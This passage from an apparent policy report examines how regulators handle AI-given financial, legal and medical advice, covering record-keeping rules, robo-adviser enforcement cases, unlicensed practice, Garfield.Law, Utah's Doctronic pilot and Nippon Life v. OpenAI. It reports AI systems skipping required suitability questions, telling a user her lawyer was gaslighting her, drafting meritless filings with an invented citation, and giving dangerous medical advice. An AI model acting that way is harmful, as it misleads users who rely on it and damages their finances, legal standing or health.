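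If the firm kept only its suitability report, the file records that the client had nine years until retirement and was comfortable with risk. Both statements may be true. She then has only her memory of a conversation to set against a tidy document, and she may well lose her complaint.

The full record shows that she mentioned the illness before the recommendation. The standing instructions required the model to ask about household income, but it never did. The risk-rating program returned "high", apparently because of her remark about bonds. An expert can conclude that the advice was unsuitable, because a household that has just lost an income may need its savings early and should not have had them all in shares.

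Nobody can reproduce the answer. The record shows that the model had the instruction and that the client did not hide the facts, but not why the model skipped the question. The firm could put her messages to the replacement model, but a better answer would only show that the service has improved. This does not affect her complaint. It matters more to other clients, because the firm can no longer test whether the old model skipped the question whenever somebody mentioned illness. The firm can still search the saved conversations for clients who mentioned illness and have an expert read what they were told.

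The record might equally have cleared the firm. If she had said, in answer to the model's question, that they lived comfortably on rent from a second house, the advice might have been reasonable despite the same £54,000 loss.

The firm should still have had her file in all three countries, because advice on a personal pension falls under one of the longer British retention periods. If the three-year rule had applied, the firm could lawfully have deleted the file just before she complained. If the flaws in a bad pension plan take twenty years to appear, almost none of these periods is long enough.

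### The industry's request to the SEC

American advisers want the rule changed, mostly for reasons unrelated to AI. In *Investment Adviser Recordkeeping Requirements* (2026), a letter of 1 May, the Investment Adviser Association and the Investment Company Institute asked the SEC to modernise Rule 204-2, which dates from 1961. Their main complaint is about a series of cases against firms whose staff discussed business by text message or personal email outside the firms' systems. The two associations say the SEC held firms to something close to strict liability, with heavy penalties, even when a firm had trained and monitored its staff and no investor had lost money.

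They want a safe harbour for any firm whose policies are reasonably designed to keep the required records. They also want a rule that does not depend on a particular technology and that focuses on advisory services, client interactions and transactions. They mention AI in only one sentence, saying that it adds to the difficulty by multiplying the amount and types of data.

The safe harbour is a fair request where an employee secretly texts a client, since the firm may have no way to capture the message. It is much less persuasive for a chatbot, because the whole conversation passes through systems the firm chose. If the record is missing, the firm usually failed to switch on recording. A closer parallel to the text-message cases is an employee who pastes a client's details into a public AI tool and sends the client the answer.

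The SEC has responded to the general complaint, but not to the letter. K&L Gates' *The SEC's New Rulemaking Agenda* (2026) describes a project on the SEC's 2026 agenda that covers the "appropriate scope" of Rule 204-2 and the burden of electronic communications, with a proposal targeted for October 2026. K&L Gates warned that such dates are unreliable and hoped the project would also clarify which records to keep when advisers use AI. The SEC does not appear to have published the proposal by early December. In September it proposed dropping a different part of the rule, on records of political contributions, according to Morrison Foerster's *SEC Proposes to Rescind Investment Adviser Pay-to-Play Rule* (2026). For now, the duty to keep communications about advice is unchanged.

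### The case against keeping everything

Privacy is the most serious objection. People tell a chatbot things that would not be on a questionnaire, including details about other people, such as a husband's diagnosis. The two associations point out that the more records a firm holds, and the longer it holds them, the more a thief can steal. The FCA also reminds firms offering targeted support that data protection law requires them to limit the personal data they use.

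Keeping records is also a burden. The SEC estimates that each adviser already spends about 185 hours a year complying with Rule 204-2, or almost three million hours across some 15,900 firms, according to PolicyRisk's *Adviser Records Roll On* (2025). The associations add that the volume of records can make the important documents harder for examiners to find. SIFMA, which represents the US securities industry, wants a narrower rule and a shorter retention period. SIFMA (2025) proposed that advisers and brokers both keep records for three years, whereas advisers must now keep them for five.

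Text takes up little space, so volume is a weak objection to keeping the minimum record. If each conversation with its documents comes to 200 kilobytes, a service with a million conversations a year produces 200 gigabytes a year, and seven years of records would fit on an ordinary hard drive. The larger expense is protecting the files and finding the right one. A firm can find files much more easily if it labels each conversation with the client, date and model version when saving it.

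The associations' priorities also support keeping most of the list. They object mainly to large volumes of preliminary or duplicative internal messages, whereas a client's conversation with an advice service is clearly a client interaction. A firm could reasonably discard the model's abandoned drafts if no tool acted on them. A three-year limit would be harder to defend, because it would let firms delete pension advice long before most clients could discover that it was bad.

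Privacy is harder to address. Rule 204-2 allows firms to replace clients' identities with codes, and a firm can store the key separately, restrict access, and delete each file when its retention period ends. But it cannot safely remove everything sensitive. In the example, the husband's illness is the most private fact in the file and the one that decides the complaint. On balance, the client is better off if the firm keeps that fact securely, because she will need it if the advice was bad.

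### Providers outside the perimeter

A developer whose general-purpose chatbot is outside the perimeter does not have to keep any of these advice records. Section 912G applies to licensees and their representatives, and the FCA's rules apply to the firms it regulates. The American rule is broader because it covers every adviser "registered or required to be registered". If a court decided that a chatbot's developer had been an investment adviser, the developer would have broken both the record-keeping rule and the registration rule.

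Other laws may require a developer to keep some data, but not to record why a fund suited a particular user. Data protection law tends to limit retention, since in the UK a company should not hold personal data for longer than it needs. A user there can ask for a copy of what the company still has. If the 58-year-old had put her question to a general chatbot, the best record three years later might be her own chat history, unless she had deleted it. It would show what the chatbot told her, but probably not its standing instructions or the exact version of the model that answered.

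## Discipline: what can be punished, suspended or put right

When a regulator finds that a human adviser has given bad advice, it can ban that person. It can do little to a program, which has no career to protect and no money to pay a fine. The regulator can punish only the firm or somebody who works there, even if the fault is in a model rented from a vendor that holds no licence.

### The sanctions and who imposes them

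On paper, the three regulators have similar powers.

| Regulator | Against a firm | Against an individual | Getting money to clients |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASIC | Licence conditions, suspension or cancellation; infringement notices; civil penalties | Bans, civil penalties, prosecution | Compensation orders from a court |
| SEC | Censure; limits on the business; suspension or loss of registration; cease-and-desist orders; civil penalties | Similar orders and penalties, and a bar from the industry | Repayment of gains; penalties paid into a fund for clients |
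| FCA | Public censure; fines; restriction, suspension or cancellation of permission | Fines, loss of approval, a ban from regulated work | Restitution orders and redress schemes |

They differ more in what they can decide alone. ASIC can cancel a licence or ban a person itself, but only a court can impose a civil penalty. The Administrative Review Tribunal can usually reconsider a cancellation or ban on its merits. At the FCA, a committee separate from the investigators decides most contested disciplinary cases, and the firm or person can then take the matter to the Upper Tribunal. The SEC can impose sanctions in its own proceedings, subject to appeal to a federal court. But since the Supreme Court's 2024 decision in *SEC v. Jarkesy*, defendants have had the right to a jury trial when the SEC seeks civil penalties for securities fraud.

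Australia also has a Financial Services and Credit Panel, which can reprimand financial advisers, order them to retrain or suspend their registration. Because the panel deals with individual humans, it has nobody to discipline if a firm gives all its advice through a program.

In Australia, ASIC must cancel a firm's licence if the firm fails to pay compensation that the Australian Financial Complaints Authority has awarded to a client and a last-resort scheme pays the client instead. ASIC has no discretion, and the cancellation can't be reviewed on its merits, as ASIC (2025) explained when it cancelled the licence of Wealth Trail, a firm in liquidation. The scheme pays at most A$150,000, so a client who has lost a large pension may still be left with a large loss.

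### The cases against automated advisers

Most of the published cases against automated advisers come from the SEC, and the FCA has no comparable series. The firms below all settled, so no court has had to rule on how far an adviser's duties extend to faults in its software.

| Firm | Fault | Penalty | What was at issue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wealthfront, 2018 | Said it monitored all accounts for trades that could undo a tax saving, but did not | $250,000 | Disclosure |
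| Hedgeable, 2018 | Advertised returns based on less than 4% of its client accounts | $80,000 | Disclosure |
| Schwab, 2022 | Hid the reason its robo-adviser held so much cash | $135 million, plus about $52 million in repaid gains and interest | Conflict of interest and disclosure |
| Betterment, 2023 | Misdescribed a tax service that did not work for some clients | $9 million | Disclosure, with algorithm faults behind it |
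| Delphia, 2024 | Claimed AI capabilities it did not have | $225,000 | Disclosure |
| Global Predictions, 2024 | Falsely called itself the "first regulated AI financial advisor" | $175,000 | Disclosure |
| Ally Invest, 2026 | Did not fully explain why it kept 30% of some accounts in cash | $500,000 | Conflict of interest and disclosure |

Wealthfront and Betterment both sold tax-loss harvesting, which means selling an investment that has lost value to reduce the client's tax, and buying a similar one. Buying back substantially the same investment within thirty days is called a wash sale, and it can lose the client the tax benefit. The SEC (2018) found wash sales in at least 31% of the Wealthfront accounts using the service, over more than three years in which the firm said it was watching for them. Wealthfront's penalty came to about two cents for every $1,000 of the more than $11 billion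 it managed. Hedgeable, which managed $81 million, paid about a dollar per $1,000.

Schwab's software did what the company wanted. According to the SEC's *Schwab Subsidiaries Misled Robo-Adviser Clients about Absence of Hidden Fees* (2022), the firm moved clients' cash to its own bank, lent it out and kept the difference between the interest it earned and what it paid clients. Its own analyses showed that holding the cash would make clients less money for the same risk under most market conditions. Testing the code for errors would not have revealed the problem, because someone had chosen the cash level to suit Schwab.

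Ally Invest did something similar on a smaller scale. It recommended its cash-heavy account by default to new robo-advice clients from September 2019 to September 2022, according to American Banker's *Ally to pay $500,000 after SEC finds robo-advisor infractions*. Clients knew about the cash, but not that Ally had chosen the amount partly to make up for charging no advisory fee. Manatt's *Ally Invest Settlement Signals Continued SEC Scrutiny of “No-Fee” Robo-Advisors* notes that the SEC did not find investor harm, so a firm can break this duty even if no client loses money.

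In the two 2024 cases, the firms had exaggerated their technology. Delphia told the public that it used clients' data to make its AI better at predicting successful companies, but the SEC (2024) found that it had no such capability. In June 2026 the SEC won a default judgment against the more obscure AI Financial Education Foundation, a "purported investment adviser", over misrepresentations in a form filed with the agency (SEC, 2026).

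### Has anyone been punished for the advice itself?

All these cases were about what a firm said or failed to say. Betterment comes closest to a case about a faulty algorithm, because its clients lost money through errors in its code. The SEC put clients' lost tax benefits at about $4 million (*In the Matter of Betterment LLC*, 2023). About $1.9 million of this arose because Betterment switched to checking accounts every other day but still advertised daily checks. Another $1 million came from an undisclosed restriction on clients who combined certain portfolios. The remaining $1.1 million came from two coding errors that disabled the service for clients who had switched it on. Each error lasted more than two years, and Betterment discovered it only after someone outside the firm asked about it.

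Even so, the SEC did not charge Betterment with giving unsuitable advice. The charges covered misleading statements, changes to contracts without notice, missing records and inadequate compliance policies. One of the provisions involved prohibits fraud on clients, but an adviser can violate it through simple negligence.

The SEC has gone further against firms that manage funds with faulty models. The SEC's *Transamerica Entities to Pay $97 Million to Investors Relating to Errors* (2018) describes models that a junior analyst developed alone, which contained numerous errors and did not work as promised. Two executives paid penalties of $65,000 and $25,000. One of them had not taken reasonable steps to make sure the models worked. That case still involved misleading statements to investors, while the 2025 case against Two Sigma, a New York investment manager, was more directly about care. Newsfile's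 *SEC Charges Two Sigma for Failing to Address Known Vulnerabilities* (2025) reports that the firm breached its fiduciary duties by failing to deal with known weaknesses in its models. It repaid $165 million to clients and agreed to $90 million in penalties. Neither case concerned a program that asked a member of the public questions and recommended an unsuitable investment.

In 2019 the Australian regulator ASIC reviewed a sample of advice from two online tools operating under the licence of a Sydney firm, Lime FS. The tools advised on matters that included life insurance, pensions and buying property with retirement savings. According to ASIC's *Lime FS Pty Ltd agrees to shut down digital advice tools* (2019), they collected too little information about clients' circumstances, and some of their recommendations conflicted with the client's goals or with each other. ASIC also doubted that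 the firm could monitor the advice. Lime FS closed both tools voluntarily, and ASIC announced no penalty.

On this record, regulators have stopped bad advice by an algorithm and punished false statements about algorithms, but there is no clear case of them penalising anyone for unsuitable personal advice that software gave to a retail client. They do pursue human advisers for such advice. ASIC's *Financial advice update February 2026* (2026) reported significant concerns about client harm in 27 files from a review of advice to set up self-managed pension funds. ASIC said it was pursuing enforcement action and asked firms to review the advice and compensate clients where necessary.

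Part of the explanation is probably that the older tools seldom give terrible advice, because their questionnaires put most people in cheap, diversified funds. Disclosure cases are also easier to prove. An investigator can compare the firm's website with its code, whereas a suitability case needs an expert to judge many clients' circumstances. American enforcement policy also favours disclosure cases. Stradley Ronon's *SEC Settles Charges with Robo-Adviser for Disclosure-Based Breach of Fiduciary Duty* notes that all but one of the fiduciary cases brought under the SEC's current chair, Paul Atkins, have rested on the duty to disclose conflicts.

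This approach works poorly for language models. A firm could truthfully warn clients that its model sometimes recommends unsuitable investments, have no conflict of interest, and go on giving bad advice. A regulator that relied on disclosure cases would have little to charge the firm with, although the firm would still owe its clients a duty of care. Australian law is more direct: it requires the provider of personal advice to make sure the advice is appropriate, whether a human or a program produces it.

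### What discipline is meant to achieve

When applied to software, discipline is best at stopping further harm. A banned human adviser may carry on under another name, but a firm that switches off a program stops its bad advice to every client at once. But sanctions apply to firms, so if ASIC suspended the licence of one firm that rents a language model, other firms renting the same model could keep making the same mistake.

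Penalties can't deter a program, so they have to deter the people who build it, buy it and decide how much to test it. Their size therefore matters. If proper testing costs a firm $1 million a year and the worst penalty it expects is $250,000, a cynical manager would skip the testing. Betterment's penalty was $9 million, more than twice its clients' losses, and the prospect of a penalty that large changes the manager's calculation. A vendor outside the licensing regime has less to lose by skipping tests, unless its customers can sue it or take their business elsewhere.

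People can be blamed only if they could have acted differently. Barr Rosenberg, co-founder of the investment manager AXA Rosenberg, wrote a model with a coding error that disabled part of its risk control. The error affected more than 600 client portfolios and caused losses of about $217 million, according to the SEC's *AXA Rosenberg*. The SEC barred Rosenberg from the industry for life and fined him $2.5 million, but it based its charges on what he did after learning of the error in June 2009 (SEC, 2011). He told colleagues to keep quiet and not to fix it immediately, and four months later he denied to the board that there was any significant error. The SEC took no enforcement action against a senior executive because he had cooperated.

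It is fair to blame a manager who hides a fault in code or ignores a warning about it, and the same approach extends quite naturally to language models. Someone who deliberately corrupts a model also deserves blame. The SEC alleges that a Two Sigma model developer did this, and FX News Group's *SEC charges quantitative model developer with defrauding Two Sigma* reports that the agency is seeking to bar him from working with investment advisers. But a language model may give bad advice even when everyone involved took reasonable care, and then there may be nobody to blame.

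A published sanction is also supposed to warn others, but the Ally case gives some reason to doubt how well this works. The SEC announced the Schwab settlement in June 2022. Three months later Ally's cash-heavy account stopped being the default for new clients, which may or may not be a coincidence. Yet according to Manatt, Ally's disclosure failures lasted nearly six years from September 2019, so they continued for about three years after Schwab, a much larger firm, had paid $187 million for much the same thing. Firms that share a faulty language model would need more than the name of one firm and the amount of its fine. They would need to know the exact version of the model and the kind of conversation that triggers the fault.

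Redress can work better when the bad advice came from software than when it came from a person. A firm that has kept proper records can search them for every client who received the same bad recommendation, whereas someone investigating a human adviser may have to open each file. The money can come from the penalty. Betterment's $9 million went into a fund for the affected clients, and all of Schwab's $187 million was for clients. The weakness is that the firm may not have enough money to pay many clients at once.

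### After the firm finds the fault

In its digital advice guide, RG 255, ASIC expects a firm to act immediately when it finds an error in its algorithm that is likely to cause client losses or break the law, and to give no advice until it has corrected the defect. ASIC says switching the algorithm off is unlikely to be enough. The firm should also have procedures for finding and contacting clients who received inappropriate advice, review any advice that may have been defective, and compensate clients who lost money. If the error is a "reportable situation", the firm must tell ASIC in writing within 30 calendar days of first knowing that there are reasonable grounds to believe it is one.

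Betterment, for example, did only part of this. When it fixed one coding error in January 2019, it knew the fault had lasted nearly three years, but it told clients only that they might have missed some savings in 2018. It credited some clients with a total of about $28,600 for that year, left out others, and paid nothing for 2016 or 2017. When it fixed the other error, it wrongly concluded that nobody had lost out. After one outside adviser asked about a separate problem, Betterment paid that adviser's clients about $9,000 but gave nothing to other clients with the same problem. Clients with vigilant advisers were therefore more likely to get money back, although clients who never notice a fault need redress most.

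Transamerica made the opposite mistake. Two of its businesses stopped using their models after learning that they were faulty, but did not tell investors. The SEC still objected, because investors had chosen strategies that they believed the models were running.

ASIC's instruction to stop advising until the defect is fixed assumes a defect that somebody can find and fix, such as an out-of-date tax rate. A language model may have a small error rate that no update removes. If 1% of its answers are unsuitable, some clients will probably lose money, and a firm that followed the instruction literally could never use the model. ASIC can hardly have meant that, since human advisers make mistakes too. A sensible firm would decide in advance which faults justify suspension. These might include any pattern of ignoring a client's illness, or an overall error rate above a stated limit.

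### Insurance for one mistake made many times

Australian firms that advise retail clients generally need professional indemnity insurance, which pays claims from clients the firm has harmed, unless they are exempt or ASIC approves another arrangement. ASIC tells digital advice firms to consider how fast their client numbers may grow and how widely a flawed algorithm could spread losses. It also warns that an insurer may treat many clients' losses from one flawed algorithm as a single claim.

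Suppose an insurance policy pays up to A$2 million per claim, after the firm has paid the first A$20,000 of each. A flawed algorithm costs 200 clients A$100,000 each, or A$20 million in total. If each client counts as a separate claim, the insurer pays A$80,000 for each, or A$16 million, unless the policy has a lower yearly limit. If they all count as one claim, the insurer pays at most A$2 million and the firm must pay at least A$18 million.

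When losses are small, treating them as a single claim can instead increase what the insurer pays. If 5,000 clients lose A$2,000 each and claim separately, every claim falls below the A$20,000 that the firm pays first, so the insurer pays nothing. If the losses count as a single claim for A$10 million, the insurer pays up to A$2 million. Either way, the firm must cover at least A$8 million itself, and a start-up with little capital might fail.

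ASIC suggests that firms check their insurance policy for gaps at least once a year, then either renegotiate it or hold enough money to cover the gaps. Firms should also tell the insurer about material changes to the business. A firm that rents a language model would be wise to agree with the insurer beforehand whether a new version counts as a material change, since the insurer may otherwise raise the question only after a large claim.

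Clients could also bring class actions over digital advice. Two partners at the law firm King & Wood Mallesons thought this was possible in September 2025, because Australian law lets clients recover losses from a breach of an adviser's duties. Dew (2025), in *Could digital advice tools place licensees at risk of class action?*, reported that only a small number of class actions had sought damages for breaches of the best interests duty, and that none involved a digital tool. Clients would have to show that the breach caused their loss, in effect by showing that they relied on the advice. The advice firm might then have a claim against the tool's developer, depending on the cause of the fault and the terms of their contract.

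### A hundred clients or a million

Suppose an incompetent human adviser has 100 clients and gives 40 of them bad advice in a year. A language model advises a million people a year and gives bad advice to 1% of them, or 10,000. The model's error rate is one-fortieth of the human's, but it gives bad advice to 250 times as many people.

The error rate is a better guide than the number of victims to whether a service should continue. The model has more victims than the adviser above, but it would take 10,000 human advisers with 100 clients each to serve the same million people. If ordinary advisers, better than the one above, gave bad advice to one client in ten, they would harm 100,000 people. Regulators can better use the number of victims to decide how quickly the firm must act and how much money it needs for compensation.

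The model's mistakes also differ from a human adviser's because every copy shares them. Human advisers have different bad habits, so a client who doubts one adviser's recommendation can ask another and may well get a better answer. If the model's advice leaves out the income a household loses when someone falls ill, it may do so for every client in that position. A second opinion from another firm that uses the same model could easily repeat the mistake, and the client would take the agreement as confirmation.

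Shared faults quickly affect many people. If an update raises the model's error rate from 1% to 5%, it gives bad advice to about 137 people a day, exceeding the human adviser's yearly total of 40 in about seven hours. If the firm took the full 30 days allowed for notifying ASIC and kept the service running, about 4,100 people would receive bad advice. A firm can repair a fault just as quickly, and correcting the model improves the advice for everyone who uses it afterwards, whereas a regulator that retrains one human adviser helps only that adviser's 100 clients.

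### When withdrawing a model does harm

Suppose the firm suspends this model for 60 days after the bad update. About 164,000 people would have used it in that time, and at an error rate of 5%, about 8,200 of them would have received bad advice. If a quarter of all the people turned away instead ask a general-purpose chatbot that gives bad advice 10% of the time, about 4,100 get bad advice there. The suspension still roughly halves the number of people who receive bad advice.

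With the original error rate of 1%, the same suspension would do harm. It would spare about 1,600 people bad advice from the model but expose about 4,100 to bad advice from the chatbot, and those in the UK would have no access to the ombudsman or the compensation scheme. On these assumptions, suspension reduces the number of people who get bad advice only if the model's error rate is above 2.5%, which is the share of users who switch to the chatbot (25%) multiplied by the chatbot's error rate (10%).

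The numbers are invented, and a regulator would rarely know where the users went. The sum also treats all bad advice as equally serious, although a very serious fault could justify suspension at a far lower rate. It leaves out the other three-quarters, who get no advice. Many of them will be fine, but someone in her late fifties may put off a pension decision for too long.

Suspension can also hurt existing clients. A service that manages portfolios may stop rebalancing them when the firm switches it off. An agent may have sold a client's bond fund and not yet bought the replacement, which leaves her savings in cash until the suspension ends. Before launch, the firm should decide who will complete or reverse unfinished transactions, and make sure a human can do it without the model.

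The firm can often suspend only part of the service. If the fault affects only clients who mention illness, it can send those conversations to a human adviser, provided it can recognise them reliably. It can also go back to the previous version if the vendor still offers it, or use a fixed questionnaire for a few weeks. RG 255 does not discuss partial suspension. Switching everything off would be right while nobody understands the fault, but once the firm knows which clients are at risk, it has much less reason to turn everyone else away.

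## Unlicensed practice in law and medicine, and the limits set by free speech

A robo-adviser can operate lawfully under its firm's licence. Law and medicine mostly license people rather than firms, and anyone who practises without a licence breaks the law, even if they do the work well.

### Why a software company cannot simply apply

To become a lawyer in New York, most people need a law degree or four years of study split between a law school and a law office. They must also pass three tests and show the state that they have the required character and fitness, according to the US District Court for the Southern District of New York's *Memorandum Opinion Granting Motion to Dismiss and Order* (2026). The state can enforce its ban on unlicensed practice through civil, criminal and contempt proceedings.

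ChatGPT scored 297 on the Uniform Bar Examination, enough to pass, according to the insurer Nippon Life's (2026) complaint against OpenAI, the chatbot's developer. But applicants to the bar must also have their character reviewed by a committee, which a program cannot do because it has no character to review.

A software company could enter finance by applying for a firm's licence, but it cannot enter legal work that way in Illinois, because a 1917 statute bans corporations from providing legal services to customers (Kalish, 2026, *Nippon Life v. OpenAI and the Future of AI Legal Work*). England licenses law firms as well as individual solicitors, which is why it could admit a firm whose work is done mainly by AI.

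American states have not always been so strict. New Hampshire gave every citizen over 21 the right to practise law in 1842, and Indiana extended it to every voter in 1851. But Illinois already had restrictions by 1841, when its Supreme Court rejected a brief signed by a litigant's unlicensed agent and said the law protected the litigant from the "ignorance, and unskillfulness of pretenders". *Upsolve v. James* (Berry and Greenberg, 2026), a summary of a brief from the libertarian Cato Institute, argues instead that established lawyers championed bans on unlicensed practice to limit competition. The two explanations could both be true, since a rule that excludes incompetent competitors also excludes cheap ones.

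### What counts as practising

The Illinois Supreme Court has defined the practice of law to include preparing court papers, drafting legal instruments of all kinds, advising clients, and "all action taken for them in matters connected with the law". Taken literally, this could cover an accountant who explains a tax rule. New York's narrower definition covers legal advice directed to particular clients, but not publications that explain the law to any interested reader. In 1967 the state's highest court held that a self-help book on estates was not the practice of law, even though the book contained sample forms and advice on filling them in.

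England lets anybody give legal advice and requires a licence only for a short list of legal tasks, such as conducting litigation. A chatbot can therefore probably explain a tenancy agreement to an English tenant without a licence, but giving the same answer in Illinois might be unlicensed practice.

Suppose a man in New York is sued over an old credit card debt. The state provides a one-page form on which he can tick his defences, including that too much time has passed to sue. A book may explain when to tick that box, but a neighbour without a law licence may not look at his papers and tell him to tick it. A chatbot is like the book in that its developer offers it to everyone, but like the neighbour in that its answer is based on his papers. The newsletter publisher in *Lowe v. SEC* did not face this difficulty because he sent every subscriber the same text.

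The man may also represent himself. If the chatbot is his tool, as a word processor would be, then he has drafted his own defence and nobody has practised law without a licence. If it is his adviser, the developer may have practised without one, since nobody else could have.

In medicine, American state laws generally allow only licensed practitioners to diagnose or treat illness, including by prescribing drugs. Prescribing is easy to recognise because it produces an order that a pharmacist can fill, but diagnosis is harder to separate from information. If a woman tells a chatbot that her calf is swollen and she is short of breath, it might reply that these can be signs of a blood clot and that she should go to hospital at once, which is advice she could also find in a leaflet. If it replies that she has probably pulled a muscle and should rest, that is much closer to a diagnosis, and she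 could die if it is wrong.

A Florida pastor makes a similar claim in a lawsuit against OpenAI. According to Law360's *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice*, he alleges that ChatGPT gave him dangerous and inaccurate medical advice, often mixed with spiritual guidance, which led him to delay care until he suffered a massive pulmonary embolism, a clot in the lungs. If his allegations are true, his injury would be the same whether a court called the advice a diagnosis or general information, so the definition matters less to a patient than to a regulator.

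### An AI-based law firm in England

In 2025 the Solicitors Regulation Authority (SRA) for England and Wales authorised Garfield.Law to provide legal services. The SRA described it as the first purely AI-based firm it had approved. Garfield's software helps small and medium-sized businesses recover unpaid debts through the small claims court, from the first letter up to the trial.

The firm holds the authorisation, and named solicitors are accountable for its standards. The SRA checked how the firm would review the quality of its work, keep client information confidential and avoid conflicts of interest. The software takes a step only when the client has approved it. It cannot propose relevant case law, because language models are prone to inventing cases. The firm must carry insurance, and it agreed to closer oversight of claims in the launch phase.

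The ban on proposing case law is sensible because it removes one of the best-known failures of legal AI, and a claim for an unpaid invoice rarely depends on precedent. The client's approval is a weaker safeguard. It stops the software from suing someone without permission, but a freelancer who uses a law firm because she cannot judge a court document is unlikely to spot a bad one, so the solicitors have to do that check.

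According to the SRA, those solicitors are responsible for all the system's outputs and "for anything that goes wrong". This sounds stricter than the rule for senior managers in UK finance, who are liable only if they failed to take reasonable steps. In the earlier example of a vendor that silently changed its model, a careful manager would have had a defence over the first 20 clients, but a solicitor held literally to the SRA's words would not. A disciplinary tribunal might well be more lenient than the SRA's press release implies, but a solicitor who accepts the post cannot count on that.

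Garfield won its first trial in 2026. Legal Futures' *First court case win for AI-powered law firm* reported that the judge awarded the client, a freelance HR consultant, the full £7,000 she was owed and dismissed a counterclaim. The software had prepared the letters and court papers, but a human barrister argued the case at the three-hour hearing, according to the Law Gazette. One win against a customer who hadn't paid is little evidence of the software's quality, but it does show that the firm was still operating a year after its approval, in claims of up to £10,000. Garfield is no longer the only AI-enabled firm that the SRA has authorised. The International Bar Association's *Future of law* discusses another, LawFairy.

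### Prescription renewals in Utah

Utah took a different approach and relaxed its rules for one company. A state programme can grant businesses temporary relief from regulations to try out AI. On 6 January 2026 the state announced that an AI system from the company Doctronic could renew prescriptions for patients with chronic conditions. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals* (2026) called this the first state-approved programme in the country to let an AI system legally take part in such medical decisions.

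The system can renew a prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days, but only for a drug that a licensed professional has already prescribed. It covers 191 common drugs, including psychiatric medicines and birth control, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*. If the system judges a renewal appropriate, it sends the prescription straight to the pharmacy and the patient pays $4, according to *The Chatbot Will See You Now* by the law firm Dinsmore. Dinsmore thinks the main legal concern is that the system is practising medicine, because it makes a clinical judgment and prescribes.

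No doctor's licence covers that judgment once the system works alone. The original prescriber was licensed but did not make the new decision. Doctronic's permission comes from an agreement with the state's AI office and the state's Division of Professional Licensing, which would otherwise be expected to object.

Dinsmore reports that physicians must review the system's first 250 renewals in each class of drug, and that afterwards about 10% of prescriptions are sampled at random. *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026), an article first published in JAMA Health Forum, instead refers to the first 250 patients. If the drugs fell into ten classes, Dinsmore's version would require 2,500 reviews, and a rare problem with one class would not be obscured by renewals of the others.

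Even if 250 reviews in a class found no errors, the true error rate could still be as high as about 1.2%, by the same calculation that applies to samples of financial advice. The continuing 10% sample is more reassuring. If a fault affected 30 patients, the sample would have about a 96% chance of including at least one of them, although the reviewer would still have to notice the fault.

The reviewer can notice only what the available information shows. A patient may forget to mention a new drug from another clinic, and the software may have no other way of finding out. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026), dated 6 May, considers whether the pilot should require access to patients' existing health records. It compares the system with how renewals are routinely decided across the US health system. The comparison is fair because a busy clinic may also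 renew a prescription without seeing the whole file, but a clinic can usually phone someone who knows the patient.

Doctronic's co-founder Matt Pavelle argues that 125,000 preventable deaths a year in the United States occur because patients do not take their medicines as prescribed. Only some of those deaths can be due to a lapsed prescription, so the figure is not an estimate of how many the pilot could prevent, but it does support the basic case for the pilot. A patient who runs out of blood pressure tablets while waiting for an appointment is at risk too, and a licensing rule that causes the wait is partly to blame.

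The agreement was to run for 12 months from signing, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026). Open Minds' *Draft Agreement Between The Utah Office Of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* dates the signing to October 2025, so the pilot would need an extension to continue past October 2026.

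### Forbidding the pretence

A state that does not want to license AI systems can still forbid them to claim that they are licensed. When Nippon Life sued OpenAI in March 2026, New York legislators were advancing a bill that would bar chatbots from posing as licensed professionals and let affected users sue, according to *OpenAI Sued for Unauthorized Practice of Law via ChatGPT*.

A rule of this kind deals with one real harm, since a patient may trust a chatbot called "Dr Smith" more than one that admits to being a chatbot. But it has little effect on the advice itself, because a program could say it is not a lawyer and then draft the same hopeless motion.

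### Nippon Life v. OpenAI

Nippon Life's account, if it is right, provides a real example of the hopeless motion. Graciela Dela Torre had sued the insurer over disability benefits. She settled in January 2024, giving up any further claims in return for a payment, and the court dismissed her case permanently. A year later she asked her lawyer about reopening it, and he reminded her of what she had signed. She then allegedly uploaded their correspondence to ChatGPT, asked whether he had been gaslighting her, and was told that he had.

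Dela Torre dismissed her lawyers and used ChatGPT to write a motion to reopen the case, according to Kalish's summary of the allegations. Two lawsuits and more than 60 filings followed, containing at least one invented citation. Nippon Life is seeking $300,000 in compensation and $10 million in punitive damages from OpenAI. It accuses the company of practising law without a licence, inducing Dela Torre to break the settlement, and aiding her abuse of the courts.

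In May, OpenAI asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing that ChatGPT is not a lawyer and does not practise law (RTÉ, *OpenAI says ChatGPT is not a lawyer, asks to dismiss lawsuit*). It also argued that responsibility lies with the people who misuse the chatbot to file faulty motions (Law360, *Nippon Life Insurance Company of America v. OpenAI Foundation et al*, 2026). The case was still pending on 9 October.

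Nippon Life relied on a statute under which no "person" may practise law without a licence, rather than the later 1917 ban on corporations, which seems designed for such a case. Kalish finds the choice odd, and points out that a friend who had given Dela Torre the same help would plainly have broken the law, because only people representing themselves are exempt. That is true of a friend who drafts court papers, but it does not settle whether ChatGPT is more like that friend or a very good book of forms.

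Kalish also accuses OpenAI of inconsistency, because it praises ChatGPT as a tool that widens access to justice while describing it as a predictor of words that can have no knowledge or intent. These claims are less contradictory than they seem, since a book of forms can help people without intending anything. Nippon Life has a better reply, which is that it is suing the company that trained the model, monitors its use and could have made it behave differently.

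Stanford Law School's *Designed to Cross* argues that the licensing claim addresses the wrong question, and that the other two claims are easier to handle because a court need not decide whether an AI can practise law. On this account, Nippon Life need only show that OpenAI's system foreseeably produced meritless filings that harmed somebody else. But the claim about the settlement is harder than that, because the complaint's own list of legal requirements says OpenAI must have known about the settlement and intentionally induced Dela Torre to break it. Nippon Life says the company knew through its monitoring of chats, but automated monitoring of a very large number of conversations is weak evidence that anybody at OpenAI knew about one disability settlement in Illinois.

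Another weakness in the licensing claim is that Nippon Life was never ChatGPT's client, and the insurer is complaining about its own legal bills. The Illinois court in 1841 wanted to protect litigants from incompetent helpers. Here that litigant was Dela Torre, who lost her lawyers and spent a year on a case she had already settled.

On 29 October 2025 OpenAI changed its terms to prohibit using ChatGPT for tailored legal advice. *Designed to Cross* dismisses this as a disclaimer that shifts blame without changing how the system behaves. The criticism is fair as long as the chatbot still drafts motions for anyone who asks. Many people evidently do ask. Kalish cites two studies that found writing flagged as AI-generated in more than 18% of filings by people without lawyers.

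### The free-speech argument, premise by premise

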